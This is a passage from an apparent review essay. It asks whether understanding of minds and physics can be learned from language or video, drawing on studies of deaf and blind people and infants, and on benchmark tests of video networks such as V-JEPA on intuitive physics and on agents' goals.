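The homesigners predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real biscuits and match the matchbox with the padlock, as if the newcomer knew what they knew. This pattern shows that they were not guessing. They also remembered the trick, because if they had forgotten it, they would have gone by appearances and given the right answer by accident. Once the newcomer had found the ceramic biscuits and the key, the homesigners predicted the next choices correctly. They also coped with practice rounds about which sticker the newcomer would like, so Gagne and Coppola conclude that they understood other people's desires.

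The homesigners had trouble with the belief task but not the photograph task, even though a photograph of a duck that has gone is out of date in much the same way as a false belief. After decades of watching people, they had not learned to predict someone's mistaken choice, at least in this test.

However, four homesigners is a very small sample. Seven of the 14 people in the comparison groups passed the biscuit test. Even if homesigners were just as likely to pass, all seven passes would fall in the comparison groups about 11% of the time. The Spanish speakers' results also raise doubts about the test. Most of them were farm workers, and the rest made and sold food. Half of them failed, though it is hard to believe that those who failed did not know that people can be mistaken.

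### The signers who created a language

Nicaragua had no schools for deaf children until the late 1970s. When one opened in Managua, its teachers had little success teaching lip-reading and finger-spelled Spanish, but the children developed their own sign language in the playground. The first cohort had no older signers to learn from. Later cohorts learned from the first and expanded the language. Signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking came fairly late.

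*Language promotes false-belief understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) compared these cohorts. As Scientific American describes the test, participants saw a series of pictures in which one boy left the room and another moved a toy. They then chose a final picture, which showed the first boy looking in either the old place or the new one. The first cohort, by now adults, used few signs for mental states and tended to fail. Younger signers, who had learned a richer version of the language, did much better. Pyers and Senghas concluded that even 25 years of social experience could not replace vocabulary for mental states.

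The Association for Psychological Science's *The Social Mind* reports that when the researchers returned two years later, some of the first cohort had improved, and so had their language. This is better evidence than the comparison between cohorts, because it follows the same people. But something else could have improved both, such as spending more time with younger signers. The improvement may also have been narrow. Five of the six first-cohort signers in Gagne and Coppola's study had taken the biscuit and matchbox tests about ten years earlier, and they did no better the second time.

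Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, studied 22 signers at a school on the Atlantic coast, using pictures with thought bubbles. In one example, a boy who is fishing thinks he has caught a fish but has hooked an old boot, and the participant chooses the picture that belongs in his bubble. Ten of the 11 people who started learning the language by the age of ten passed, compared with 4 of the 11 who started later. The number of years they had been signing made no significant difference. Morgan and Kegl suggest that there may be a critical period for learning about false beliefs, but one of the four late starters who passed first encountered the language at 29.

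The same people also retold a silent cartoon in which Mr Koumal sees a rich woman drop a bundle of banknotes and argues with himself, as an angel and a devil, about returning it. Morgan and Kegl counted how many of eight mental states each person described. Early learners averaged 6.6 and late learners 5.6, which is not a significant difference. Even people who had failed the thought-bubble test described wishes, doubts and decisions, but they had difficulty when a character did not know what had happened. They tended to leave out that the woman did not know she had dropped the money, and that Mr Koumal did not notice when a beggar later took it.

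A follow-up in Peru, *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018), tested 35 deaf people aged 6 to 22, with between 0 and 16 years of language experience. Thirty-four passed the photograph task, but only 7 passed the biscuit test and 11 the matchbox test. The role of language was less clear than in the earlier study. Participants who were older and had more language experience were more likely to pass the biscuit test, but language experience did not predict success on the matchbox test. If false-belief understanding requires language experience, as the title states, we would expect language experience to matter for both tests.

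### Deaf children of signing and of hearing parents

Deaf children whose parents sign have a full language from birth, so comparing them with other deaf children separates the effects of deafness from those of a lack of conversation. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews decades of such comparisons. In one of the best known, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave children three false-belief tasks. Deaf children from signing homes passed an average of 2.7, and hearing preschoolers passed 2.5. Deaf children who had learned to sign late passed only 1.4, although their average age was over nine. Teachers rated the two signing groups about equally good at language, and their non-verbal intelligence was similar.

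Early access to sign may not be enough if a child's school does not teach in it. Meristo and colleagues tested deaf children in Estonia and Sweden on eight tasks, including harder ones about sarcasm-like misunderstandings and social blunders. Children of deaf parents averaged 6.6 if their school taught in sign as well as speech, the same as hearing children. Those in schools that relied on speech and lip-reading averaged 4.5, no better than children who had learned to sign late. Families do not choose schools at random, so the schools may not be the cause, but the result suggests that children need to keep talking to people about such misunderstandings and blunders.

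Restoring hearing early seems to help. In one study, 25 children who received cochlear implants between 6 and 18 months of age scored 3.8 out of 6 on a set of tasks about desires, beliefs and emotions, compared with 4.0 for hearing children of the same age. Children who received implants later have often done worse.

Late signers might simply find the questions harder to follow. To look for effects beyond test performance, Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, scanned children's brains while a narrator told stories in American Sign Language. All the children signed fluently, but some had first met the language as late as seven. The researchers concentrated on the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear that in adults responds particularly to stories about what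 people think and want. They measured how selective it was with the index

100 × (mental − social) / (mental − physical),

where each word stands for the region's response to one kind of story. Social stories described people's looks and relationships but not their thoughts, and physical stories described physical events. The index is 100 if social stories produce no more response than physical ones, and 0 if they produce as much as stories about thoughts. It averaged 55 in 15 children who had signed from birth and 26 in 8 who had started late. The late starters' brains responded to stories about thoughts, but also responded strongly to other stories about people, a pattern typical of younger children.

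Richardson and colleagues conclude that early conversation directly shapes how children come to think about minds. Their other results make this less certain. The brain region's selectivity did not predict how well children did on tests of understanding minds, and in adults it did not depend on the age of first exposure to language. Late exposure also did not change how children's brains responded to a silent film. Late starters answered 80% of simple false-belief questions correctly, compared with 82% for the others. Late exposure may therefore slow the development of a specialised brain region without preventing anyone from acquiring the concept of belief.

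The same children also answered questions about moral judgement. When the story was in sign, late starters got 70% right and children who had signed from birth got 91%. When it was in pictures with little language, late starters got 74% and the others 73%. Delayed access to language evidently affected how well children reasoned about right and wrong in a story, but these results don't suggest that it left them unable to make such judgements.

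### What people blind from birth know about seeing

People who grow up blind learn about sight without experiencing it. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl called Kelli who used "look" to mean exploring things with her hands. When told to look up, she reached upwards, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back. But she understood that other people could look at things without touching them.

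Blind adults know a great deal about sight. Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, and both groups made much the same fine distinctions between peeking and staring, or between glowing and sparkling. Bedny, Rebecca Saxe and others also found that blind and sighted adults use the same brain regions to think about other people's beliefs. In both groups, activity in the right temporoparietal junction differs between beliefs based on seeing and beliefs based on hearing.

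Since nobody can hear or touch a sparkle, much of what blind people know about sparkling must come from what others say. Testimony can therefore teach someone about an experience they have never had, and a language model reading about pain is in roughly the same position. But for blind people, language extends a concept they already have from other sources. They know what it is to perceive something because they hear and touch, and they have their own experience of being mistaken, for example about where they left their keys.

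Lack of sight may cause delays as well. Researchers have often found that blind children pass false-belief tests later than sighted children. *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* (Begby 2023), which is critical of such tests, notes that psychologists have speculated since the 1950s about similarities between blind and autistic children, as Peterson and Siegal later did about deaf children. A blind child cannot see what a speaker is looking at and a deaf child cannot hear what a speaker is saying, so both may miss the connection between the speaker's words and gaze. It is therefore too simple to say that understanding suffers when language is missing but not when only sight is.

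### The replication record of infant tests

If infants understood false beliefs before they could talk, the test would probably be the reason the homesigners failed. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched for a toy in the right place despite having reason to think it was elsewhere. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked towards the place where a mistaken person was about to search.

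This second result has not held up. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), two of the original researchers and their colleagues showed the original films to 160 children aged 24 to 26 months. Only about half the children looked at the correct place, even when predicting the action did not require thinking about false beliefs. The researchers concluded that the method cannot test whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs, which leaves open whether they do.

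The ManyBabies consortium then used new films to test an easier question, whether viewers look in different places depending on whether a character knows where something is. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports that 703 adults did, but that 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not show the predicted difference. Toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where a character's goal would take it, so they could follow simpler films. The toddlers in the main study may not have distinguished knowledge from ignorance, or they may have done so without showing it in their gaze.

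Some positive evidence remains. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) describes an experiment in which a character wanted a toy that had moved from one box to another. If two would-be helpers had seen the move, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the toy in it. If the helpers had not seen it, toddlers preferred the one who opened the empty box, where the toy used to be. The inference is impressive, but other laboratories have had trouble repeating findings that toddlers prefer helpers.

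Even reliable results of this kind might not show that toddlers attribute false beliefs. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that a child could pass some of these tests by tracking only what others do and don't know. A child can expect someone who missed an event to behave differently from someone who saw it without representing the mistaken belief itself.

Meristo and Surian describe a similar test of ten deaf toddlers from hearing families and ten hearing toddlers, average age 23 months, in which researchers tracked where the children looked. The groups did equally well when a character's belief was true, but the hearing children did better when it was false. This is weak evidence that conversation matters before children can say much themselves, because the groups were small and the failed replications cast doubt on eye movements as a measure at that age.

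### The concept, the practice and the test

Language could supply the concept of belief. Words like "think" and "know" draw attention to mental states, and a sentence such as "Sally thinks the biscuit is in the drawer" can be true even when the drawer is empty. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* argues that language plays this kind of role. In deaf children with language delays, vocabulary and command of such sentences predict success even on false-belief tests with hardly any words, so language seems necessary for the reasoning and not just for understanding the question. But people may silently describe pictures to themselves, and those who do this well can have an advantage even on a test with few words.

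The first signers in Nicaragua are evidence against the idea that people get the concept of belief from testimony. No older signer had told them about beliefs and their language had few words for them, yet half of them passed the biscuit test. They could talk to one another, though, and years of arguing, joking and misunderstanding one another would have given them practice in dealing with people who knew different things. Richardson and colleagues observe that even a question like "Where are my keys?" is evidence of what the speaker wants and does not know. Children of deaf parents scored lower in lip-reading schools than in schools that taught in sign, which fits the idea that practice matters.

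Begby thinks the tests are misleading and that homesigners' everyday behaviour is better evidence. Homesigners make sure others are watching before they gesture, take turns in conversation, and repeat or change a gesture if the other person seems not to have understood. Begby concludes that they recognise that other people lack information they have. This behaviour does show that homesigners are clearly aware of other minds. But repeating a gesture requires them to notice only that the other person has not understood, and predicting that someone will confidently choose ceramic biscuits requires more than that. The homesigners could be good at recognising ignorance and still poor at predicting error, just as the signers who retold the cartoon were better at describing wishes than deception.

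The failures may also have a simpler explanation. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they have missed, and all the experimenters in Gagne and Coppola's study could hear, so a homesigner might reasonably have assumed that the newcomer already knew about the biscuits. Using a deaf newcomer would test this. Researchers could also show homesigners the ManyBabies films, which require no answer and to which adults respond differently depending on whether a character is knowledgeable or ignorant. Gagne and Coppola recommend tests of this sort because homesigners who failed to predict a choice might still look towards it.

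Until someone runs such tests, the case that language provides practice with the concept is stronger than the case that the concept originates in language. Even that practice may be hard to get from film. The homesigners had inherited human brains, took part in family life and could learn from their own mistakes, yet they still failed to predict other people's mistakes. A network trained on film has none of these advantages, but its training includes far more examples of people searching for things where they left them, and corrects every wrong guess about where they will look.

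## Physical knowledge in networks trained on video alone

The homesigners in Nicaragua show that learning about false beliefs by watching can be hard even for humans. Physical objects should be easier to learn about, because cups and walls follow the same rules in every film. To test what video networks have learned about objects, researchers have used the kind of violation-of-expectation test that psychologists use with infants.

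### V-JEPA's results on IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel

V-JEPA, Meta's video network, learns by predicting the internal representation of hidden parts of a film. Its training clips last up to three seconds and have 16 frames, and researchers hide large blocks of the picture for the whole clip. After training, they give the network some past frames, have it predict the representation of the frames that follow, and measure how far off the prediction is:

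*S* = ‖*p*(*f*(past)) − *g*(future)‖₁.

Here *S* is what researchers call surprise, *f* is the encoder, *p* is the predictor, and *g* is the slowly changing copy of the encoder. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. If the network predicted (2, 5) and the film gave (3, 3), the error would be 1 + 2 = 3, though the real lists are much longer.

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) calculated this error for pairs of videos that matched except that one broke a law of physics. They counted an answer as correct if the impossible video had the higher average error, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, two sets of simulated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses videos of real objects. Untrained copies of the network scored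 close to 50%, so its design alone cannot explain the results.

Some of the rules were much easier to learn than others. The figures below come from a smaller V-JEPA trained only on tutorial videos.

| What the network had to expect | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Objects follow continuous paths | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
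| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
| Objects pushed off a platform fall | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Objects dropped in the air fall | GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Objects do not change direction by themselves | GRASP | 62% | 54% |

On GRASP, V-JEPA was not significantly better than untrained networks at expecting objects to keep their colour, to be solid, or to move when hit. It also failed InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity, but those tests depend on an earlier scene that introduces the objects, and V-JEPA's memory is too short to include it. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects to understand how they interact.

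V-JEPA scored over 70% on every IntPhys property even when the researchers trained it on only 128 hours of tutorial videos, which they describe as a week of video. A young infant is awake for 128 hours in about two weeks. But V-JEPA went through the same videos about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video, whereas an infant experiences each moment once.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. This is a fair conclusion for the simple scenes in IntPhys, but for each property tested, the researchers gave the network whichever number of past frames produced the best score. That choice depends on knowing which property is being tested, which an infant isn't told. Using the same number of frames for every property lowered V-JEPA's scores but left them above chance.

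They also concluded that predicting representations was key, because VideoMAEv2, a network that fills in missing pixels, did little better than untrained networks. Two multimodal language models, which accept video as well as text, did just as badly when asked which film was impossible. Both comparisons were narrow, since the language models date from 2024 and VideoMAEv2 was the only pixel predictor in the study.

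### IntPhys 2 and the attempt to train on SAYCam

Later the same year, several of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,416 realistic videos, made with a video-game engine, have shadows, cluttered backgrounds and, in many of them, a moving camera. Objects also stay out of sight for longer. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick obstacle on it. The ball can roll straight on only if the path is clear, and can swerve only if the obstacle is there. A network that finds swerving harder to predict would therefore pick out the impossible video when the path is clear, but choose wrongly when the obstacle is there.

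People judged 96% of the main set correctly. V-JEPA scored 54% and its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 58%, even though the researchers reported only each network's best of about a dozen runs. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more video but also did worse than V-JEPA on the original IntPhys, an easier test, with 87% against 98%. Bordes and colleagues suspect that the new videos require more short-term memory than the networks have. If so, V-JEPA may represent hidden objects as still existing but lose track of a particular one after a few seconds. This would seriously limit its ability to understand people, who often act because of things that happened minutes or years earlier.

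Infants learn from different visual data, seen from a low viewpoint in a few familiar rooms. SAYCam contains 472 hours of such data, filmed by cameras worn on the heads of three young children. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. They concluded that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough for a model to learn intuitive physics.

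However, none of the networks tested did much better. V-JEPA 2 scored 52% after training on over a million hours of video, and the V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. Because nearly every network fails this test, the results cannot show which training videos are best.

The SAYCam network also had far less training than Garrido's networks, which had processed about 276 million clips. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, calculated from the SAYCam network's saved settings that it had processed about 467,000 clips, or roughly 260 hours of film, which is less than one pass through the collection. An infant does not see 276 million clips either, so the result suggests that V-JEPA learns less efficiently than an infant, but it does not show that film from a child's viewpoint lacks the necessary information.

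Su and colleagues point out that head-camera film records what a child sees but not what the child does, and suggest adding data on movement. So far there is only slight evidence that other physical data would help. *Time-JEPA* (2026) describes a video network trained with physical time series, which are measurements recorded over time. The network scored 57.8% on GRASP, 2.2 percentage points more than a matched network trained without them.

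### Problems with measuring surprise by prediction error

A network's prediction can be wrong for reasons unrelated to physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with a simulated ball that drops towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each case the ball either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling. Stopping over the hole and falling through the platform are impossible, while the other two outcomes are normal.

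V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, both over the hole and over the platform. This was the right result for the hole but the wrong one for the platform, where the ball could only keep falling by passing through a solid surface. Perhaps a sudden stop is harder to predict than a continued fall.

Hristov and colleagues also classified films as impossible when the error exceeded a fixed threshold. This threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible films, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform. In another experiment, repeating a still frame throughout a clip usually produced more error than the original moving film, and changing the colours of a whole clip reduced the error. A high error alone therefore doesn't show that the network has detected something impossible.

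A bias against stopping or any other movement would not explain the 98% on IntPhys, because IntPhys has the same balanced design as its successor, so the bias would cancel out and leave a score near 50%. The ball experiment also tests solidity, and V-JEPA had already failed solidity tests on GRASP and InfLevel. The criticism is more serious for studies that lack this balance, which is harder to achieve with people. An experimenter can make falling impossible by adding a platform, but has no similarly simple way to make it impossible for a person to want something.

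The average error can also hide where in the picture the network went wrong. If a ball vanishes and most of the extra error comes from the wallpaper, the network has given the right answer for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai marked the time and place of each violation and compared the error there with the average. They did this for several networks, including a V-JEPA they had trained on BabyView, another collection of video from young children's head cameras. At one stage of its training, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. The average was right in 19 of these, and the error in the marked area was right in the other 24.

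Much of this disagreement may be noise, because the network was no better than chance at that stage by either measure. When Xu and Cai counted only the marked area, one of the most extensively trained networks got slightly better at recognising continuous paths, rising from about 68% to 73%. The SAYCam network fell from about 80% to 54% on the same task, so its apparent success came mostly from outside the marked area. Measuring error at the right place is a sensible check for any network. Psychologists have sometimes found that infants' gaze towards one part of a scene likewise reveals a reaction that total looking time misses.

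Training also affects these problems. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compares two small networks that predict the results of actions in simple simulated tasks. In one task, the standard network's error rose about as much when an object changed colour as when it jumped to another place. A network with a modified training method responded 7.5 times as strongly to the jump as to the colour change. Sensitivity to colour is therefore avoidable in networks that predict representations.

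### Physical knowledge in pixel predictors and video generators

Several results contradict the idea that a network has to predict representations to learn physics. Bordes and colleagues found that Cosmos, a model built to generate video, scored 85% on the original IntPhys. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to tell possible films from impossible ones using the internal activity of three video generators. On IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes for the best generator were right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input were right only 50% of the time, so the information must have emerged inside the generators.

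But the choice of probe can reverse such rankings. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues tested several probes on IntPhys 2 in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026). They counted a scene as correct only if both possible films scored as more plausible than both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six with random scores. With a simple probe, the video generator LTX-Video got 50% of scenes right and V-JEPA 2 got 39%. With a probe that could follow changes over time, LTX-Video got 48%, V-JEPA 2 got 66%, and VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, got 74%.

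Probes are also weaker evidence of learning from video alone. Researchers train them on examples labelled possible or impossible, so people supply part of the answer. A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. The generators that Esmati and colleagues tested produce video from written descriptions, so their training included captions, which are testimony.

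A generator can also produce convincing video without getting the physics right. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 video generators pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. For example, a box might sit a few millimetres before or beyond the point where it would fall off a table. A generator passed a pair if it continued both pictures correctly. Random guessing would pass 25% of pairs. The best generator passed 18.3%, and none passed more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs.

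The generators scored below chance mainly because they usually produced the same outcome for both pictures, which guarantees a failure. When Luo and colleagues changed a scene in equal steps, the generators switched outcomes no more often at the point where the box should start to fall than elsewhere. Telling the best generator the correct outcome raised its score to 73.7%, so its main difficulty was predicting the outcome, though it also had some trouble depicting it.

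Gemini 4 Argon, a recent multimodal language model, answered 87% of the real-world pairs correctly in words, and 93% when it could write code to measure the picture. The best generator got 31%. The 2025 finding that such models are close to chance at physics is therefore out of date, at least for this kind of question. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from text. People write a great deal about things falling off tables, but the model has also trained on images. V-JEPA was not included in the Flip Test because it does not produce video.

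### A world model trained on children's head-camera film

A network that predicts pixels provides more encouraging evidence about footage from children. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained it on 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children. The network receives one complete frame and a random tenth of a frame filmed up to half a second later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. The complete frame shows what things look like, and the fragments of the later frame show how they have moved.

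The researchers then test the network by making small changes to its input. To find out which parts of a picture belong to one object, they move a small patch and see what else moves in the network's prediction. If they move part of a cup's handle, the rest of the cup should move with it and the table should stay still. With methods like this, the network could separate objects and judge which of two points was further away, without training on labelled examples of either task.

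The physics test used short scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects, for example by pushing one into another or pulling away the object underneath. The network scored close to 100% in almost every category. A version trained on just 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well, even when it received the video roughly in the order the child had lived through it. V-JEPA 2 also scored close to 100% with its usual training, but did worse after training on video from children.

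This is good evidence that ordinary film from one child contains enough information to learn some physics, and that V-JEPA itself is at least partly the cause of its difficulties with such film. But the test is much easier than IntPhys 2. The network was given the hand's final position in advance, and its prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting picture was. The test does not cover hidden objects, since the network compares only two frames and has no memory beyond them.

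The network's designers also supplied some of the knowledge. The network learned which parts of a picture move together, but the designers decided that such parts make up an object, and they wrote the procedure for finding objects. Aw and colleagues compare these procedures to circuits that evolution might have built into the brain. On their view, a child could inherit a small set of ways to use what it learns, and learn the rest. The child would still inherit something, though less than Spelke's core knowledge theory proposes.

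Some components of the network consistently followed the hand when predicting where an object would go. They could be the beginning of an ability to detect agents, or they might follow anything that pushes an object. Replacing the hand with a rod, as Woodward did with infants, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Human choices in the training film

None of V-JEPA's training film came with a written explanation, but people had already chosen what to show. Its original training set combined three collections:

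- Kinetics has about 650,000 clips of roughly ten seconds each, covering 710 activities such as kayaking and ironing.
- Something-Something has about 200,000 shorter clips of simple actions, such as throwing or uncovering something.
- HowTo100M has about 1.2 million tutorials on subjects such as cooking, or 15 years of film in total.

These choices affected what the network learned. A V-JEPA trained only on Something-Something scored close to chance on IntPhys, one trained on Kinetics did better, and one trained on HowTo100M's tutorials did best. Training on just 128 hours of tutorials was enough to beat chance clearly, so HowTo100M's advantage did not come only from its size. A person making a tutorial points the camera at the work, keeps it in view and cuts out the waiting, which partly solves Levine's problem of selecting what matters.

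Choosing and editing film is not testimony in the strict sense, and it can hardly be how a network learns that hidden objects still exist. Anyone filming a kitchen, for whatever reason, will record cups that go behind kettles and come out again. But the same choices could reveal much more about goals. A clip of ironing is in the Kinetics dataset because someone judged that it showed ironing, so its boundaries already separate that activity from whatever the person did before and after. Tutorials mostly show people succeeding at what they set out to do, so a network trained on them gets unusually good evidence that people act efficiently, which inverse planning assumes.

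Film from children's head cameras avoids most of this selection, because nobody frames the shots or edits out the dull parts, though some choices remain about when to record. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), SAYCam's families recorded about two hours a week, and the organisers encouraged them to record one hour at a fixed time and the other at a random time. SAYCam also covers only three babies in four homes, while Ego4D, a collection of film from adults' head cameras, has 923 participants at 74 sites, according to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025). A model trained on SAYCam did very poorly on film from Ego4D.

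A child's head camera also points wherever the child turns. Infants turn towards faces, movement and whoever is interacting with them, partly because of the inherited preferences found in newborn studies. The footage therefore has little human editing, but evolution has influenced what it shows. A network that learned about agents from it would have benefited from the infant's inherited preferences, even though it started with none of its own.

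### From physics to goals and beliefs

Physics is a useful comparison because it shows what training on video alone can do in favourable conditions. Every frame obeys the same physical laws, so training examples are plentiful, and a programmer who simulates a scene knows for certain which version is impossible. If networks had learned nothing about objects from video, we would have little reason to expect them to learn about people from it. The IntPhys results show that they can learn something about objects, though so far only in simple scenes.

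Goals are less directly visible than physical regularities. A falling cup and a rolling ball obey the same law of gravity, but two people who walk into the same kitchen may want different things, and so may one person on different days. People do behave alike in some ways. They go round walls and usually pick up the things they reach for, so learning these patterns would help a network predict movement. V-JEPA was trained on enormous numbers of such movements, yet it matches people's judgements of social scenes poorly.

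Beliefs are even harder to learn from video. To predict that someone will look for her keys in the wrong drawer, a network has to track where she last saw them. That may have been an hour earlier, but V-JEPA's training clips last three seconds. Help and harm depend on how one thing affects another, and V-JEPA was weak even on collisions between objects. Value judgements don't even have a clear equivalent of a physically impossible film, because cruel acts are physically possible.

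## Tests of video models on agents, goals and social relations

A film can show an agent breaking a habit, though it can't show a physically impossible wish. If an agent has gone to the same object eight times and then goes to a different one, even though nothing blocks its way to the first, a viewer who has worked out what it wants should be surprised. Woodward's reaching task uses this kind of surprise to test infants, and psychologists and computer scientists at New York University have adapted it to test neural networks.

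### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) presents thousands of silent animations of plain shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight introductory films and then a test film with two possible endings. The preference task follows Woodward's design. In the introductory films, an agent always goes to the same one of two objects. The objects then swap places, and in the test film the agent goes either to its usual object or to the other one. A network that has learned only the agent's movements will have a lower prediction error when the agent goes to the other object, which is the wrong ending.

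Four other tasks test whether a network can predict that:

- a second agent need not share the first agent's preference
- an agent will settle for its second choice if walls enclose its favourite
- an agent will fetch a key only when a locked barrier blocks its way
- an agent will take the shortest path, unless it has wandered about inefficiently in the past.

The networks first trained on 28,000 simpler episodes, always with the expected ending. Some showed an agent finding its way round walls to a single object, and others showed an agent consistently choosing the same one of two objects right beside it. To pass the preference task, a network had to combine what it had learned from both kinds of episode. Gandhi and colleagues tested one network that predicted the next frame of the video and two that predicted the agent's next action. They counted an answer as correct if the network's largest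 prediction error was greater for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so guessing would score 50%.

The video network scored over 99% on tests of whether an agent would keep to an efficient path, but only 48% on preferences. It and one of the action networks usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. The other action network scored 26% on preferences, well below chance, because it had learned the location the agent went to rather than the object. The video network also predicted efficient movement for agents that had always moved inefficiently. It had learned from film of moving shapes that agents take short paths, which is one of the assumptions behind inverse planning, but it had not learned to infer an agent's preferences from its choices.

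Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the animations to 11-month-olds over Zoom in two experiments, with 26 and 58 infants. In both, infants looked longer when the agent went to the new object after the swap, and when it took a detour it no longer needed. The evidence on preferences was weak, with *p*-values of 0.040 and 0.049, but both experiments found the same effect.

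On two tasks, the infants did not behave as the benchmark's designers expected. They showed no clear difference in looking when a new agent replaced the old one, or when walls enclosed the agent's favourite object. A network that fails these tasks therefore lacks no ability that the infants showed on them. The clearest contrast is on the preference task, which the infants passed after eight short films and the networks failed after 28,000 episodes. But the infants had also spent 11 months watching people, while the networks had seen only shapes on a grid.

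Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, later trained a video transformer, a newer kind of network, on the same benchmark. It matched infants more closely than the earlier networks had, but it still made characteristic errors.

### A Bayesian model with the concepts built in

A model based on inverse planning did far better, scoring at least 96% on all five tasks (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022, *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*).

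| Task | Video network | Two action networks | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for an object | 47.6% | 26.3%, 48.3% | 99.7% |
| Separate preferences for separate agents | 50.3% | 48.7%, 48.2% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible favourite | 74.0% | 76.9%, 81.6% | 99.7% |
| Key and barrier | 79.9% | 67.0%, 77.9% | 98.5% |
| Efficient paths | 83.1% | 88.8%, 82.5% | 96.0% |

The model gives each agent two hidden properties. The agent's preferences, θ, are the probabilities that it will choose each object, and β is the reliability of its planning, as in inverse planning. The model's initial estimates of both are uncertain, and it updates them after each film.

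The arithmetic for preferences is simple. Suppose there are two objects, A and B, and the model initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. After *k* visits to A and none to B, the probability that the agent will choose A next is

(*k* + 1) / (*k* + 2).

After eight visits to A, the probability of another is 9/10, so the probability of a visit to B is 1/10. If a new agent appears, the model starts again at 1/2. If walls enclose A, the model drops A from the list of possible goals, and a visit to B becomes certain. One short formula and these two rules handle the three preference tasks on which the networks did worst.

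The designers supplied nearly everything that makes the model work. They specified that agents have lasting preferences, that each agent pursues one goal at a time, and that agents differ in efficiency. They wrote the rules of the grid, including what keys do and what each step costs, and supplied a planner to calculate the best route. They also gave the model the position of every object, so it didn't have to find agents in the pixels. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit this built-in knowledge for the model's success. As with SIMPLE, the result doesn't show whether a model could learn the concept of an agent from film.

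### Supplying part of the concept

A learner might not need the whole theory built in. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman tried building in a single detector, for "movers", which are moving patches of the image that reach something still, which then moves as well. (The models of helping and hindering are by a different Ullman, Tomer.) Most movers in everyday film are hands, so the program could collect pictures of hands without anyone labelling them and use these to learn to recognise hands that were not moving anything.

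The program then used hands to learn about gaze. People usually look at an object as they pick it up, so the object's position at the moment of contact indicates where the person is looking. The program used these moments as training examples and learned to estimate gaze direction from a picture of the head. Its one built-in rule selected the moments from which it could learn about hands and eyes, without specifying that either was important.

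In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) supplied the missing concept as a label instead. In their clip-art scenes, an actor moves towards one of two objects, and the objects then swap places. The network predicts whether the actor will go left or right. Animate actors, such as a girl or a dog, go to the same object as before, while inanimate ones, such as a suitcase, go to the same place. One network received the bare label "animate" or "inanimate" with each actor, and an otherwise identical network did not.

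The labelled network reached perfect accuracy after training on 320 examples. The unlabelled one reached about 80%, or 87% with four times as many examples. Treger and Ullman then tested both networks on actors that neither had seen, showing them how each actor had just behaved so that they could in principle work out its kind. The labelled network was again perfect, while the unlabelled one reached 65%, not far above the 50% it would get by guessing.

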